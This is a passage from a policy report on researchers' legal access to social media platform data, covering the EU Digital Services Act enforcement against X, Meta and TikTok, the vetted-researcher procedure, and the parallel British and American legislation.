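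The Commission answered the practical objections by limiting its ruling to qualifying researchers. X may still ban everyone else from scraping and use technical checks to identify them. X's textual argument is stronger because the article does not mention scraping, and EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not treat them as binding. The Commission's best reply is that the right would mean little if a platform could sue researchers for copying public data they are entitled to receive. No EU court has yet ruled on this reading.

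Researchers also cannot be certain in advance that they qualify. Marsh and Seiling expect that X may block a team that scrapes without asking, and that the team would then have to show X that it meets the conditions. A cautious university might therefore ask first, even though the Commission does not require it.

### The free-speech objection

US officials have described the fine as an attack on free speech. Shortly before the Commission announced it, Vice President JD Vance said the EU was punishing X for refusing to censor. The House Judiciary Committee presented the text it released as a secret censorship decision.

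The findings on data access do not fit that description. Under Article 40(12), the Commission ordered X to let researchers collect posts that anyone can read and that X sells in bulk, not to remove posts or suspend accounts.

Critics have better grounds for concern about how regulators use the research. The DSA also requires very large platforms to reduce the systemic risks they identify, and the Commission treats disinformation as a source of such risks. Regulators could therefore use a study of false claims on X as evidence when they later demand that X change what it shows. People who distrust regulators' judgement about what is false have reason to worry about this.

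Restricting access to data would be a poor remedy for censorship concerns, however. Article 34 lists harm to freedom of expression among the systemic risks, so researchers can use Article 40(12) to test whether a platform has suppressed lawful opinions, including under pressure from the EU. Critics of the DSA need the same records of posts and their reach as researchers who study disinformation. Limiting what regulators may demand of platforms would address concerns about censorship more directly.

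### X's action plan

The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for correcting its data access and advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). On 15 June 2026, the European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators that supervise the DSA, judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission nevertheless accepted it on 16 July after clarifying several points that X must take into account (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*).

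X promised free access, faster and more accurate screening, and terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. It has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. Any assessment of X's compliance in December 2026 therefore comes before the deadline.

The new terms should also protect eligible researchers from X's charge of €15,000 per million posts, because scraping would no longer in itself be a breach. But X's promise not to sue does not oblige it to let scrapers through, and Bekavac and Palmieri warn that the commitment will be of little use if X blocks eligible researchers by technical means. They also note that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate".

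They recommend that the auditor compare what the API returns with what users see. An auditor who checked only that X had a form, a fee waiver and a revised contract could approve a service that still left out much of the public debate.

### The court challenge and the US intervention

X and Musk have asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul the decision. The main cases are T-114/26, brought by X's Irish operating company and X Holdings, and T-121/26, brought by Musk. X.AI Holdings, another of Musk's companies, has brought a parallel case on eight grounds. It asks the court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, the part addressed to X.AI Holdings (EUR-Lex, 2026). Such cases do not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so X has to carry out its action plan unless the court orders otherwise.

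X also says that the Commission's tight controls on access to evidence undermined its defence. In *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*, Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) expect this dispute to reach EU judges. If X won on that ground, the court could annul the fine without deciding whether researchers may scrape.

On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene in support of X and Musk. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice accuses the Commission of extending its authority to American companies that do not operate in the EU. It objects to the Commission's decision to hold Musk personally liable along with the companies. Under the corporate-veil principle, a company's owners are not usually liable for its debts and breaches. The Department also objects that the Commission involved other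 companies Musk owns that have no connection to X.

The objection about Musk and his other companies raises a serious legal question, because the Commission treated them as one economic unit that together is the "provider" of X. The claim about companies outside the EU's reach is weaker for X itself, which serves Europeans through an Irish company that the decision also names. The court could release Musk from liability and still uphold everything the Commission decided about researchers.

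The Commission said the next day that it had a very solid case and was ready to defend it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). No judgment is known as of early December 2026. If the court interprets Article 40(12), its ruling will matter to every very large platform, since so far they have had only the Commission's interpretation and a few national decisions to follow.

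### Meta and TikTok

In 2024 the Commission also opened investigations under Article 40(12) into Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu. Three of the five come from companies founded in China, so the Commission has not investigated only American companies.

On 24 October 2025 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had broken their duty to give researchers access to public data. It said that their application procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. These complaints differed from the main ones against X. Meta and TikTok offered free research tools and, at least in TikTok's case, approved most applicants, so the Commission had to consider what data approved researchers received.

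The findings are preliminary, and the companies can inspect the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission decides. If it confirms a breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Meta denied breaking the law. TikTok said that relaxing its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with the EU's data-protection law and asked regulators to explain how to reconcile the two. Its concern has some basis, because researchers who collect posts in bulk also collect personal data. But Article 40(12) already makes data protection a condition of access, and TikTok can ask for stronger security without supplying incomplete data.

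TikTok settled a related case on 5 December 2025, the day X was fined, by making binding promises to improve its advertising archive. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reported that the Commission's investigation of TikTok's data access remained open after that settlement. Similar promises could end that investigation without a fine and bring researchers improvements sooner than years of litigation would.

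### Suing X in Germany

Researchers can sue platforms themselves without waiting for the Commission to act. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin that studies online political debate, has sued X twice with help from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil-rights group that brings test cases.

They filed the first suit on 4 February 2025, less than three weeks before Germany's federal election, and the Berlin Regional Court ruled for them in under 72 hours, Euronews (2025) reported. The court ordered X to provide all its publicly available data until shortly after the vote, according to heise online's *X must grant researchers access to data on the Bundestag election*. X contested the order, and the court lifted it after a hearing. X never had to hand over any data in the case, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*.

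DRI lost because it had waited too long to sue. German courts grant emergency orders only to people who act quickly, usually within one or two months of learning about the problem. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, explain that DRI changed its approach for its next project, on Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026, by setting X strict deadlines and going to court as soon as X refused. All three work for the organisations that brought the case.

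The second suit depended on whether a German court could hear it. Under EU rules, people must normally sue a company in the member state where it is based, which for X is Ireland. Litigation there is expensive, and few research projects have a budget for it. The judge in the first case had accepted jurisdiction, but a different judge at the same court declined it in the second.

On 17 February 2026 Berlin's Higher Regional Court, the Kammergericht, reversed that decision. EU jurisdiction rules make an exception for torts (civil wrongs other than breaches of contract), and the court held that denying a researcher data can count as a tort. DRI could therefore sue where it worked. The court ordered X to give DRI API access without a volume limit until 30 June for a study of coordinated fake accounts and foreign interference.

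The court also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without relying on the Commission to act for them. X argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was an activist group with political aims. The court rejected both arguments and accepted that an organisation can hold the right. It found DRI's security plan adequate because DRI had described how it would protect the data and who could see them. It also accepted the requested period, 1 January to 30 June, as proportionate to the study of an April election.

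*Data access under the DSA*, by DRI's law firm Hausfeld, describes the judgment as final and concludes that researchers based in Germany can now enforce their right there. This is a little too confident, because German courts often follow the decisions of higher courts but generally do not have to. The ruling also does not bind courts in other member states. An emergency order is easier to obtain before an election than for a project without a fixed date. A team studying how X's algorithm changes political opinions over several years might have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, which would take much longer. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle for the whole Union where researchers may sue.

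## The European procedure for non-public data

A research group that wins a case like Democracy Reporting International's gets public posts and counts. To find out who saw those posts and why, it needs data that platforms don't publish, which it can request under Article 40(4) of the DSA. A national regulator reviews the researchers and their project and, if it approves them, orders the platform to provide the data. The DSA became law in 2022, but researchers had to wait for detailed rules on how to apply. The European Commission set out those rules, known as the delegated act, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025.

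### What researchers can request

Researchers may request any type of data from a very large platform, provided they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them. The delegated act gives examples that cover most of what outsiders have lacked:

- users' profiles and networks, with histories of what each person saw and engaged with
- the data a recommender system uses to personalise a feed
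- the results of A/B tests
- figures on how advertisers target people and what they pay
- information on content moderation, including logs of changes to the systems and archives of moderated posts and accounts

If a dispute like the one over Lula's reach arose in the EU, a research team could request the exposure data, ranking log and records of account restrictions that an audit would need. The platform's A/B tests might help the team estimate the effect of the fault, but the delegated act does not oblige a company to run a new experiment for researchers.

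### Data catalogues and the meaning of "data"

Each platform must publish a catalogue that describes its data and suggests how researchers might access them, because outsiders cannot easily ask for records they have never seen. The catalogue should cover data related to the risks that the platform has identified in its annual assessments. It need not be complete, and researchers may request data that it leaves out.

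*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compared the catalogues that platforms have published since November 2025. Meta and Google linked to datasets and APIs that already existed. TikTok, Amazon and Temu provided tables of mainly numerical measures. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on content moderation, but its catalogue is little help to anyone studying elections. In the September 2026 lecture that Bruns reports, Katrin Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Her institute, GESIS, was about to launch a website to monitor them.

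Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", although both rely on the EU's existing definition of personal data. Annabell argues that companies benefit from this gap. Annabell also analysed ten submissions on the draft rules, which covered 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Booking.com and Amazon wanted the word to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving researchers raw data at all. Meta said companies should not have to create new data, for example by building tools to log something they do not currently record.

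The definition that Booking.com and Amazon proposed is hard to reconcile with the final text, whose examples include changelogs and moderation archives. Meta has a better argument, because a platform may ask for changes to a request when the data do not exist. If a platform does not record where each post appeared in a user's feed, researchers cannot recover that information later. Companies could exploit this rule by logging less, but they need detailed records to run their recommender systems and charge advertisers.

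Annabell is more concerned that the companies' narrow view will become the norm even though it has no legal force. Applicants have to describe the data they want, including its format and scope, which is much easier when a catalogue lists it. Researchers might therefore request only what the catalogues offer, and those who work with documents rather than numbers would lose most. This is plausible, but nobody can test it until there are approved requests to compare with the catalogues.

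### From application to decision

Researchers apply through an online portal run by the Commission. A project that covers several platforms needs a separate application for each.

The Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA, makes the decision in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), it was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. The Dutch coordinator, ACM, decides for Snapchat, Booking.com, AliExpress and Wikipedia.

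A team in the EU can apply directly to the deciding coordinator or go through the coordinator in its own country, which writes an initial assessment and forwards the file. Coimisiún na Meán expects a large number of applications, so its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply through their home coordinator. Under Article 40, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the deciding coordinator must take due account of the home coordinator's assessment but makes the final decision. Under the Law Reform Commission's revised *Broadcasting Act 2009*, an application forwarded from another country counts as one made in Ireland.

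This affects where researchers can appeal. The German coordinator told its advisory board that applicants can challenge only the final decision, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026). Democracy Reporting International was able to sue X in Berlin over public data, but a Berlin team whose Article 40(4) application is refused by the Irish coordinator would have to contest the refusal in Ireland.

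The deciding coordinator has 80 working days from submission to approve or refuse an application. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal order that specifies the data, the start and end dates of access, and the security arrangements. It must also publish an overview of the request on the portal, where other researchers can see it.

#### How a platform can object

The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment, on only two grounds. The first is that it does not have access to the data, perhaps because they do not exist or because encryption makes them unreadable to it. The second is that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, such as different data that would serve the same purpose, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide.

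When a platform cites security or trade secrets, the coordinator must consider how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it. Commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to work on the platform's servers, but not an automatic refusal.

A platform that loses can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and the mediator cannot overrule it. If the two sides fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands.

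The table applies these limits to an application submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. It assumes that everyone used all the time allowed, and it does not count Irish public holidays as working days.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator approves and sends the reasoned request | 80 working days | 23 February 2026 |
| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days | 10 March 2026 |
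| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days | 25 March 2026 |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 1 April 2026 |
| Both sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 30 April 2026 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 26 June 2026 |

The limits add up to 175 days, 145 of them working days, so a fully contested application takes about eight months. A team that wants data in time for an April election has to apply the previous August, probably before it knows who the candidates are.

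The procedure can take longer than eight months. A coordinator may take more than 80 working days in justified cases if it gives reasons and a new date. Either side can also go to court during or after mediation, and the delegated act does not limit how long a court may take. The Irish law firm Matheson advises that a platform may need to appeal as soon as it receives the reasoned request if it thinks the researcher is entitled to no data at all.

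#### How researchers receive the data

The coordinator, not the platform, decides how researchers access the data. For less sensitive material, the platform might send files or open an interface. For individual users' histories, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse data but cannot take copies. The environment's operator must log who uses it and provide enough computing power for the project.

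These rules avoid several problems with the platforms' own research contracts. A platform cannot make vetted researchers delete or refresh their data, or stop them from using standard software, unless the reasoned request includes that restriction. A team studying a bot network could therefore keep the evidence after the platform had removed the accounts, provided the coordinator allowed it to hold a copy. The platform must also supply codebooks and other documents that explain the data.

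### Seven conditions

Applicants must meet all seven conditions in the table. The evidence comes mainly from the delegated act.

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | An employment contract or proof of another legal link |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration about the specific project |
| Disclosure of funding | The funder, the amount, the duration and any pending applications |
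| Security, confidentiality and data protection | An account of the risks and safeguards, with a legal basis for using personal data |
| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons for requesting these data over this period |
| A relevant purpose | A research plan on systemic risks in the EU and the platform's measures against them |
| Publication | A commitment to publish the results free of charge |

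Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers for applicants, explains that they must be free of commercial interests to meet the independence condition, and that disclosing such an interest is not enough.

The Irish regulator says the term "research organisation" may include universities and also civil-society groups that conduct scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. Other non-profits and unaffiliated researchers can use only the separate right to public data.

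Applicants also have to consider whether public data would be enough. If they could get the same data elsewhere, they must explain why that source is inadequate. Poor quality and an unsuitable format are valid reasons under the delegated act, so a team can use this procedure to obtain public posts that a faulty research API does not return.

### A refused request for TikTok data

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate whose videos had spread widely on TikTok, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The country's Constitutional Court annulled the result in December, and the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks. *If at first you don't succeed* describes how Goanta and Iamnitchi tried to find out whether paid influencers and political live streams had unfairly amplified candidates.

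Their team consisted of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities. They asked for public TikTok posts with certain hashtags or from certain accounts, which they could not collect reliably because of problems with the platform's API. They also asked for non-public data on reshares outside TikTok and on content users had reported, along with TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The definition of data that Booking.com and Amazon proposed would have excluded those guidelines.

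The team submitted the application to ACM on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán refused it on 19 February 2026, after 78 working days by the Irish calendar. It found that the applicants had failed five of the seven conditions:

- They had not proved their status as researchers.
- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
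- They had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames they requested.
- They had not explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when doing so.

That leaves funding and the purpose of the research. The regulator apparently accepted that hidden political advertising on TikTok could be a systemic risk, but it rejected the application because of how the team had documented its case.

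Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They worked full-time at universities and should have been able to prove it easily, but they submitted documents in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator accepts. They had assumed that applying in the Netherlands would put them under Dutch administrative law, but learned that the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion in an Irish procedure.

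They had also prepared the application like a research funding proposal, with the data-security plans that had satisfied funders before. They now think applicants should treat it as a legal case that a platform may challenge in court. In their view, the university itself should submit the application and involve its lawyers, data protection officer and information-security staff from the start. Teams from several universities would also need contracts between them that settle who is liable if data leak.

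They also regret applying too early. According to MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026), Coimisiún na Meán had published guidance for applicants by 20 February, the day after it refused them. Later teams can follow that guidance, so the procedure may be easier for them than it was for a team that applied on the first day. But this team was better prepared than most. It included a lawyer, and two of its members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on implementing Article 40. If they misunderstood which country's law applied, a team of political scientists with no legal training would probably do no better without help.

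### Applications, refusals and approvals

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media, and their topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. AlgorithmWatch, for example, has requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results.

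No researcher had yet obtained any data when *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official who said that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start. Four months later, on 16 September, Weller said that coordinators had still not approved any requests. No approval is known as of early December 2026, more than 13 months after the portal opened.

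This is slow compared with the deadlines. If coordinators had kept to 80 working days, they would have decided all 49 applications by about 10 September, six days before Weller spoke. By then, each should have ended in a refusal, a withdrawal or an extension. Even the fully contested application in the table of time limits would have ended in June.

Nobody has published a complete count of refusals, but there have been at least two. One is the TikTok case, which went through the Netherlands, and the other went through Germany. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026) states that by June the German coordinator had forwarded three applications to Ireland, which had refused one and not yet decided the other two.

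Researchers had withdrawn another six German applications because they could use the simpler route to public data. If coordinators elsewhere saw the same pattern, many of the 49 applications may not have needed this procedure. But in January the German coordinator said it had no feedback yet on whether public data had met those teams' needs.

The lack of approvals has several possible causes. Applicants are inexperienced, and Weller said coordinators question them over several rounds before considering approval. Most applications also end up with one Irish regulator, which has limited staff. No coordinator is known to have issued a reasoned request, so platforms cannot have caused the delay by objecting to one. Nobody yet knows how X or Meta will respond to an order for users' exposure histories, and the first such order may well end up in court.

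### Whether the vetting is too strict

Strict vetting is easiest to justify for individual users' viewing histories. A record of everything someone watched over six months can reveal their politics, health or sexuality, and others may still be able to identify them after their name is removed. Aleksandr Kogan, who passed Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica, was a university researcher, so an academic post alone is not enough of a safeguard. In Germany, the coordinator consults the data protection authorities on applications, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025).

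Platforms also have legitimate secrets. Someone who knew exactly how X detects fake accounts could create ones that escape detection, and a competitor could copy a recommender system that took years to develop. A secure environment protects these secrets less well than it protects personal data, because a researcher can leave with an understanding of how a system works without copying any files. Coordinators can therefore require a non-disclosure agreement as a condition of access. They would have to word it carefully, since researchers must publish their results and a broad agreement could let a platform suppress criticism. The Princeton team turned down Facebook's data in 2021 because it feared this.

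Vetting by a regulator also stops platforms from picking agreeable researchers and makes it harder for them to dismiss a vetted researcher as an activist or a security risk.

The application requirements are a heavy burden for small teams. According to Weller, applicants need a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment and security that meets ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards. A large university already employs people who can prepare these documents. A non-profit with five staff may qualify as a research organisation but be unable to afford the application. GESIS now advises applicants, which should help, but it cannot provide a small organisation with secure servers or a legal department.

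The rules also make it laborious to change plans. A doctoral student who wanted to compare TikTok, Instagram and YouTube would have to submit three applications and might receive three different answers. The student would have to apply again to extend the access period or use the same data for a different question, and a colleague who joined later would need a new application to see the data.

Coordinators could reduce these burdens without weakening privacy. The delegated act already requires them to match the conditions of access to the sensitivity of the data. TikTok's internal moderation guidelines and the overall results of an A/B test contain little or no personal information, so researchers should need less security to read them than to analyse millions of viewing histories. Coordinators could also check simple matters in the first week, such as whether an employment certificate is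 in the right language, and let applicants correct any errors. Goanta and Iamnitchi, however, accept a heavy burden of proof for such sensitive research and worry that poorly prepared applications waste the regulators' limited time.

The restriction on sharing data is harder to defend. Vetted researchers may not show the data to peer reviewers, even though reviewers could examine it in the same secure environment without taking copies. If a team reported that TikTok had favoured one candidate, TikTok could check the finding against its own records, but the journal's reviewers could not. Other academics who doubted the result would have to apply for access themselves and wait up to 80 working days for a decision.

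## Access legislation in the United Kingdom and the United States

The EU has a procedure for giving researchers access to non-public data, though they have not yet received any through it. Britain and the United States have no such procedure in force. British ministers have had full power to create one since August 2025 but are not known to have used it. In the United States, senators have introduced a bill with a similar aim three times since 2022, but no vote on it is known.

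### The British power to require access

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a section on research to the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes platforms and search services responsible for protecting users, especially children. The new section allows, but does not require, the Secretary of State to make regulations requiring these companies to provide information for independent research into online safety. Research counts as independent if it is not done on behalf of such a company, so charities and journalists could qualify as well as academics, unless the regulations narrow the group.

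The regulations could create "researcher access notices", which would work much like the EU's reasoned requests, and back them with inspections, fines and criminal offences. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could run the system, or the minister could set up a new body. The minister could also charge researchers, companies or both.

Companies would not have to hand over legally privileged material, or personal data if doing so would break data protection law. But anyone judging whether a disclosure would break that law must take the new duty into account, so a platform could not refuse merely because it had no legal basis for sharing the data before the duty existed.

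The subject of the research may matter more. The DSA lists harm to civic discourse and elections as a systemic risk, while the British power covers "online safety matters", defined as matters relating to Ofcom's online safety functions. A study of a foreign state's bot network should qualify, because platforms must act against illegal foreign interference. A study of whether a feed favours one party's lawful posts is less likely to qualify. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, an industry-side commentary, describes the term as potentially very broad, and its scope may remain unclear until ministers publish regulations or a court interprets the Act.

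### Ofcom's three options

The Online Safety Act also required Ofcom to report on researchers' access to information from online services. Ofcom held seven roundtables and received 39 responses to a call for evidence. It consulted Meta and Reddit as well as academics and charities. *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025) found that researchers had fewer APIs available and faced more legal risk when scraping, and that researchers and companies had little trust in each other. The report set out three ways to improve access.

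The cheapest option is to explain what existing law already permits, particularly for scraping and data donation. Researchers would have to build and pay for their own collection tools, and they would still get only public and donated data.

Parliament could instead require platforms to run access schemes themselves, with a regulator to enforce the duty. Platforms would approve the researchers and provide the data, which would avoid the cost of a new vetting body but give researchers no say in which data they received. Platforms might also reject most applicants, as X did with almost all its early applicants under the DSA.

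Ofcom's last option is an independent intermediary that could vet researchers and pass their requests to platforms, or hold the data itself. It could give researchers access to non-public data, but it would be expensive, and Ofcom was unsure whether any existing body had the skills. Ofcom concluded that no single option would meet every need and that the government could combine several.

### The Taskforce's recommendations

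Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, set up the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce in July 2025 to advise on how to use the new power. The Taskforce has no authority over platforms. In June 2026, it complained in *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* that the government had still not published a plan for acting on Ofcom's report. No regulations under the power are known as of early December 2026.

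The Taskforce's final report, published on 9 September, proposes three routes to data access: clearer guidance on scraping in the public interest, a standard process for data donation, and an intermediary established by law (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The Taskforce also wants platforms to keep providing APIs, especially for research that needs real-time data.

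Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, explains that the three would proceed at different speeds. Guidance on scraping could come soon, followed in the medium term by a safe harbour, a law that protects researchers from liability if they meet certain conditions. Data donation would move from one-off exports of past activity towards continuous sharing through an API. The intermediary would take longest, because the government has yet to settle its funding, governance and technical design.

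This order makes sense, but guidance alone would do little to protect researchers from lawsuits. The Information Commissioner, who supervises data protection, can tell universities when scraping complies with privacy law, but cannot stop X from suing for breach of contract. Even a British safe harbour might not be enough, because X's terms send disputes with British users to Irish courts under Irish law. Parliament would have to write the protection to override such clauses, and even then an Irish judge might not apply it.

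The Taskforce gathered evidence for a year from researchers, regulators, civil society and policymakers. The case studies in its June report illustrate the problem but do not measure it. Megan Wood of Born in Bradford, a long-running health research programme, explained that asking children how long they spend online does not show what they see there. Katharine Dommett, a professor of digital politics, wrote that researchers cannot answer basic questions such as who is active in an election campaign and whether campaign material is authentic or a deepfake. Dommett co-chairs the Taskforce with Amy Orben, who wrote the remaining case study. A count of British projects that failed for lack of data would have made a stronger case to ministers.

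Ministers can also expect resistance from platforms. In February 2026 Ofcom used its own powers to demand figures on how many posts platforms had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. Meta, TikTok and X challenged the demands in court that October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Ofcom said it had already narrowed the request. Since these companies contested a demand for totals, they will probably resist even more strongly if asked to give academics individual records.

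### What the American bill would require

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) would create both a right to non-public data and a safe harbour for scraping. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, introduced the current version on 1 December 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025). It keeps the main provisions of the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), judging by the summary *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* from PRIA, a bill-tracking service.

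Under the 2023 text, researchers at American universities and non-profits would apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF would judge a project's scientific merit and identify the data it needed, and the Federal Trade Commission would set the privacy and security conditions. A platform could appeal to the two agencies on the grounds that it could not provide the data, that access would endanger security or privacy, or that the safeguards were too weak. If it then withheld data, the researcher could sue.

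The bill covers platforms that have at least 50 million monthly American users and whose main purpose is to let people interact with each other's posts and to show them advertisements. That definition would include Facebook and TikTok but probably not ChatGPT or Google Search.

The FTC would also have to make platforms release some data publicly. A public archive would contain posts that at least 10,000 people had seen and posts from major accounts. It would include each post's view count and information about how much the platform had recommended or restricted it. In a dispute like the one over Lula's reach, people could start with evidence from that archive instead of leaks. Platforms would also have to describe their ranking algorithms at least twice a year, including the most important signals and any significant changes.

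Another provision would require platforms to publish a representative sample of public posts, weighted by how often people saw them, which would help researchers measure exposure to AI-generated content. If AI-generated images made up 0.5% of the images of a candidate but 20% of the views, a weighted sample of 2,000 of these images would contain about 400 AI-generated ones, compared with about ten in an unweighted sample. Their share of the weighted sample would directly estimate their share of views, although researchers would still have to identify which images were AI-generated.

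The bill gives federal agencies a troubling amount of control over the research. The FTC would review every analysis before publication for personal information and trade secrets, and researchers could not challenge the rejection of a project in court under the Act. The bill forbids rejections based on a researcher's political affiliation, but that protection is weaker without a judge to enforce it. The State Department's action against people who study misinformation gives academics reason to want an independent appeal.

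### How the safe harbour would work

Researchers could use the safe harbour without applying to anyone. The 2023 text would protect any person who collects public information or advertisements from a platform to inform the public about matters of public concern. Information would count as public even if people had to log in to see it. The protection would cover scraping, browser extensions that volunteers install, and sockpuppet accounts. In return, researchers would have to protect users' privacy, take reasonable steps to avoid misleading users with research accounts, and avoid placing a material burden on the platform's systems.

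In 2025 Coons drafted a narrower version as an amendment to a bill on child sexual exploitation. The U.S. Senate's *Establishing a Safe Harbor for Research on Platforms* contains the text. The 2023 version rules out all civil claims and criminal liability for qualifying collection, while the amendment rules out lawsuits by platforms and their owners. The amendment also says that qualifying collection is not unauthorised access, which should prevent charges under the main federal anti-hacking law. PRIA describes the current bill's protection in terms close to the amendment's.

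Under the amendment's wording, X could not have sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for scraping public tweets, and it could not claim $15,000 per million posts from a qualifying research team. The protection would apply even if the team had agreed to X's terms. It would also cover posts that a platform recommends to a sockpuppet account.

The wording leaves several gaps. A platform could still close researchers' accounts or block their software, as Facebook did to the New York University team. Users could still sue over copyright. AlgorithmWatch's volunteers would have needed to filter out friends' private posts, because information restricted to a specific audience does not count as public. The amendment also covers only services that mainly host users' content, so Google could still sue an academic for scraping its search results. Proposals to protect people who test AI models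 would need separate wording.

### Why Congress has not passed it

The bill's sponsors released a draft in 2021 and introduced the bill on 21 December 2022, less than two weeks before that Congress ended. Their first version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), would also have amended the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The sponsors dropped that amendment in 2023 and gained three Republican cosponsors, but ProPublica's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* lists no action after the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

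The current version went to the same committee, and a second Republican, David McCormick, signed on to the bill in January 2026. *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), from Senator Chris Coons's office, lists Mozilla, the Anti-Defamation League and the American Psychological Association among its supporters. The bill was still in committee in August.

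That month the committee approved a package of children's safety bills (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*, 2026). The vote on one of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, was unanimous (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026), so the committee can agree on technology bills when it gives them priority. PATA also has Republican and Democratic sponsors, but it requires more of two federal agencies and most directly benefits researchers, who have less political influence than parents. No public record shows which members, if any, have blocked it.

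The bill remains formally pending after the November 2026 elections. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. There is no known state law that gives researchers comparable access.

### The constitutional objection

If Congress passed PATA, platforms would probably argue that it violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the amendment by requiring platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because those reports would have forced companies to take positions on contested subjects. Companies could raise the same objection to PATA's reports on ranking, in which they would have to explain which signals matter most. The Supreme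 Court also recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that choosing posts for a feed can be protected expression, and companies can argue that disclosing those choices lets officials pressure them.

Supporters can reply that governments routinely require businesses to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed governments to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In 2022, the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits applied that standard to social media laws in Texas and Florida and let most of the disclosure rules stand, although the Supreme Court later set both decisions aside on other grounds. A view count is a fact, and a platform that gives records to a vetted researcher expresses no opinion to the public. PATA's moderation statistics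 would also follow each company's own rules, whereas California chose the categories itself.

This reply is convincing for posts, view counts and existing records, but weaker for written explanations of an algorithm. Trade secrets raise a separate problem, because forced disclosure can amount to taking property, for which the government must pay. The safe harbour avoids the compelled-speech objection because it does not require companies to disclose anything. Congress could pass the safe harbour without the disclosure requirements, as Coons's amendment proposed.

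### Comparison with the European Union

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States (PATA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Power unused | Bill in committee |
| Who qualifies | Independent researchers for public data; members of research organisations for non-public data | Regulations would decide | Researchers at US universities and non-profits; journalists and others for the safe harbour |
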